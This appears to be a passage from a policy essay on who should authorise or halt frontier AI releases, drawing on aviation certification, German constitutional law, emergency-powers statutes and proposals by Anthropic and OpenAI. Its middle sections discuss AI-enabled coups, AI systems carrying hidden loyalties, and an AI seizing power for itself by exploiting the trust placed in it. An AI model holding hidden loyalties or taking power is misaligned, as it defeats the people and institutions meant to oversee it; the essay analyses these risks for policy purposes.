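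A regulator with the power to block a product still depends heavily on what the manufacturer tells it. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two crashes killed 346 people, and Congress tightened the certification system in 2020.

Both proposals attracted suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* saw both genuine concern and business interest in OpenAI's plan. It noted that mandatory reviews favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. The plan would bar federal agencies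 from using models that haven't been through a recognised evaluation.

These suspicions are probably partly right, but they apply differently to the two companies. OpenAI would keep the decision that matters most to it and escape stricter state rules. Anthropic offered the government a power that could take its newest product off the market, and two days later officials removed the product without any of the safeguards the company had asked for. A predictable regulator would still suit Anthropic better than another surprise letter, but it would suit Anthropic's customers better too, so the company's self-interest isn't much of a reason to reject the idea.

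### What the legislature has to decide itself

Congress could not sensibly vote on every release. It is harder to say which decisions only elected members should make and which they can leave to officials.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced this question over a nuclear reactor at Kalkar in 1978. German law requires parliament to decide "essential" matters itself, especially those that affect basic rights. The court held that parliament had done so when it chose to allow nuclear power and set the level of protection. Parliament could require precautions that matched "the state of science and technology" and let officials apply that phrase as knowledge improved, instead of writing the technical standards itself. The court reasoned that a fixed technical rule might protect people less well over time.

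For frontier AI, the comparable choices are which harms count and whether a model's benefits can justify a risk of catastrophe. The legislature should also decide what happens when tests are inconclusive, as some of Anthropic's have been. The outcome then depends on whether the developer has to show that the model is safe or the government has to show that it is dangerous, and that choice could determine the outcome of more releases than any technical threshold.

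Officials can then choose the tests, set qualifications for evaluators and judge particular models. If two honest officials could agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree on whether to release it because they value safety and progress differently, the legislature has left them a decision it should have made. No statute will prevent every such disagreement, but the FRONTIER Act's open-ended comparison of benefits and risks leaves a lot of room for them.

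Leaving details to an agency doesn't guarantee speed, either. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents that still has no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing a rough definition that applies until the agency adopts a better one.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, questions whether release should be the main checkpoint. She told Axios that companies want to launch quickly, so tests required before launch are likely to be rushed. Staff could also misuse an unreleased model, or an adversary could steal it. She would have a technically capable agency assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, along with outside audits and legal liability. The Hugging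 Face attack supports her view because it happened during an internal test.

### Control of access as a source of power

Officials might also misuse control over AI deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, examine the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, so a leader would need far fewer human allies.

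"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could build or order AI systems that are openly loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone could hide a loyalty in systems that other people then trust. Or a small group inside a government or a company could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as cyberattack, weapons design and strategic planning.

South Korea shows how much a legislature can depend on the reluctance of soldiers and police. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members got into the building, some over the fence, and 190 of them voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later noted that citizens had resisted and that soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively. An automated force that followed its commander might have kept the members out.

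The danger matters for release decisions because whoever controls access can keep the best models from opponents. A president could give his own agencies a model months before Congress, the courts or a rival party could use anything similar. Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 already requires that no supplier be able to disable an AI system the security agencies rely on. That protects soldiers if a company suddenly changes its mind, but it also removes one way to refuse an unlawful government order. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should be subject to courts and legislation as well as commanders, possibly through an "off switch" held by judges.

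Critics object to several steps in the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated access does not by itself lead to disaster. Anyone who predicts disaster has to explain how influence turns into harm and why courts, elections or other means of correction fail. The paper adds that wide access creates its own problem of monitoring dangerous abilities. Some people go further and argue that a few trusted bodies must hold the strongest systems if AI makes weapons cheap and hard to defend against.

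Another dispute concerns AI that seizes power for itself. If that would be much worse than a human dictator, a measure against human coups could do more harm than good by making an AI takeover more likely. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* replies that the two dangers are linked, because a person attempting such a coup has to trust AI systems with power and can't easily use other people to check them, which gives a disloyal system an opportunity to seize power. The overall effect probably depends on the measure. Audits for hidden loyalties help against both dangers, while publishing the weights of every powerful model would prevent a monopoly but give attackers the same abilities.

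Nobody has shown that today's models could replace an army, or that the US government has used its control of access against political opponents. These risks are still a reason not to give either a president or a company sole control, because a legislature would struggle to recover power after losing it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar supported giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. Congress could begin by requiring that whenever executive agencies get early access to a model, a technical office that works for Congress gets it too. This would slightly increase the risk of a leak.

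### A stop that lapses unless someone confirms it

Some countries let the executive act first in an emergency but require it to seek approval soon afterwards. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers must put emergency regulations before Parliament, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Canada's Emergencies Act also requires a vote. When Justin Trudeau's government declared an emergency over trucker protests on 14 February 2022, the House of Commons confirmed it a week later by 185 votes to 151. The government ended the emergency two days later, before the Senate voted.

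Canada's example suggests that legislators can act within days when the law sets a deadline. During the Covid pandemic, British ministers avoided the vote by relying on public health law instead of the 2004 Act, and Parliament often approved restrictions weeks after they had taken effect. An emergency rule for AI would therefore need to block other ways of avoiding a vote, including export letters.

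The deadline also has to be short. Under a 30-day limit, the shutdown would have ended before anyone had to vote, but a seven-day limit would have required Congress to confirm the June order by 19 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. Republicans controlled both chambers and might well have backed the president, but the administration would have had to give them reasons first, and members would have had to vote on the record. The law should also bar officials from reissuing a lapsed order on the same facts.

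A court is a better choice than Congress when an order concerns a single company. A judge can hear evidence from both sides in private and ask whether officials treat similar models alike, whereas members of Congress might vote based on their feelings about the company or the president. Anthropic's option of a provisional stop that a court must uphold fits this case. Congress is better placed to confirm a stop that covers a whole class of models or lasts for months, because the country then has to decide how much progress to give up for safety. The law should guarantee a vote that no committee or filibuster can block, so that such a stop doesn't lapse through inaction.

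None of this helps when the executive should act and doesn't. An administration friendly with a developer, or afraid of falling behind China, could ignore an evaluator's warning, and there would be no order for anyone to confirm. The law would then have to let someone outside the administration ask a judge to stop the release. The FRONTIER Act gives this right to some state attorneys general, but only when a developer breaks its own safety framework. Congress could extend it to cases where an independent evaluator has found a catastrophic risk.
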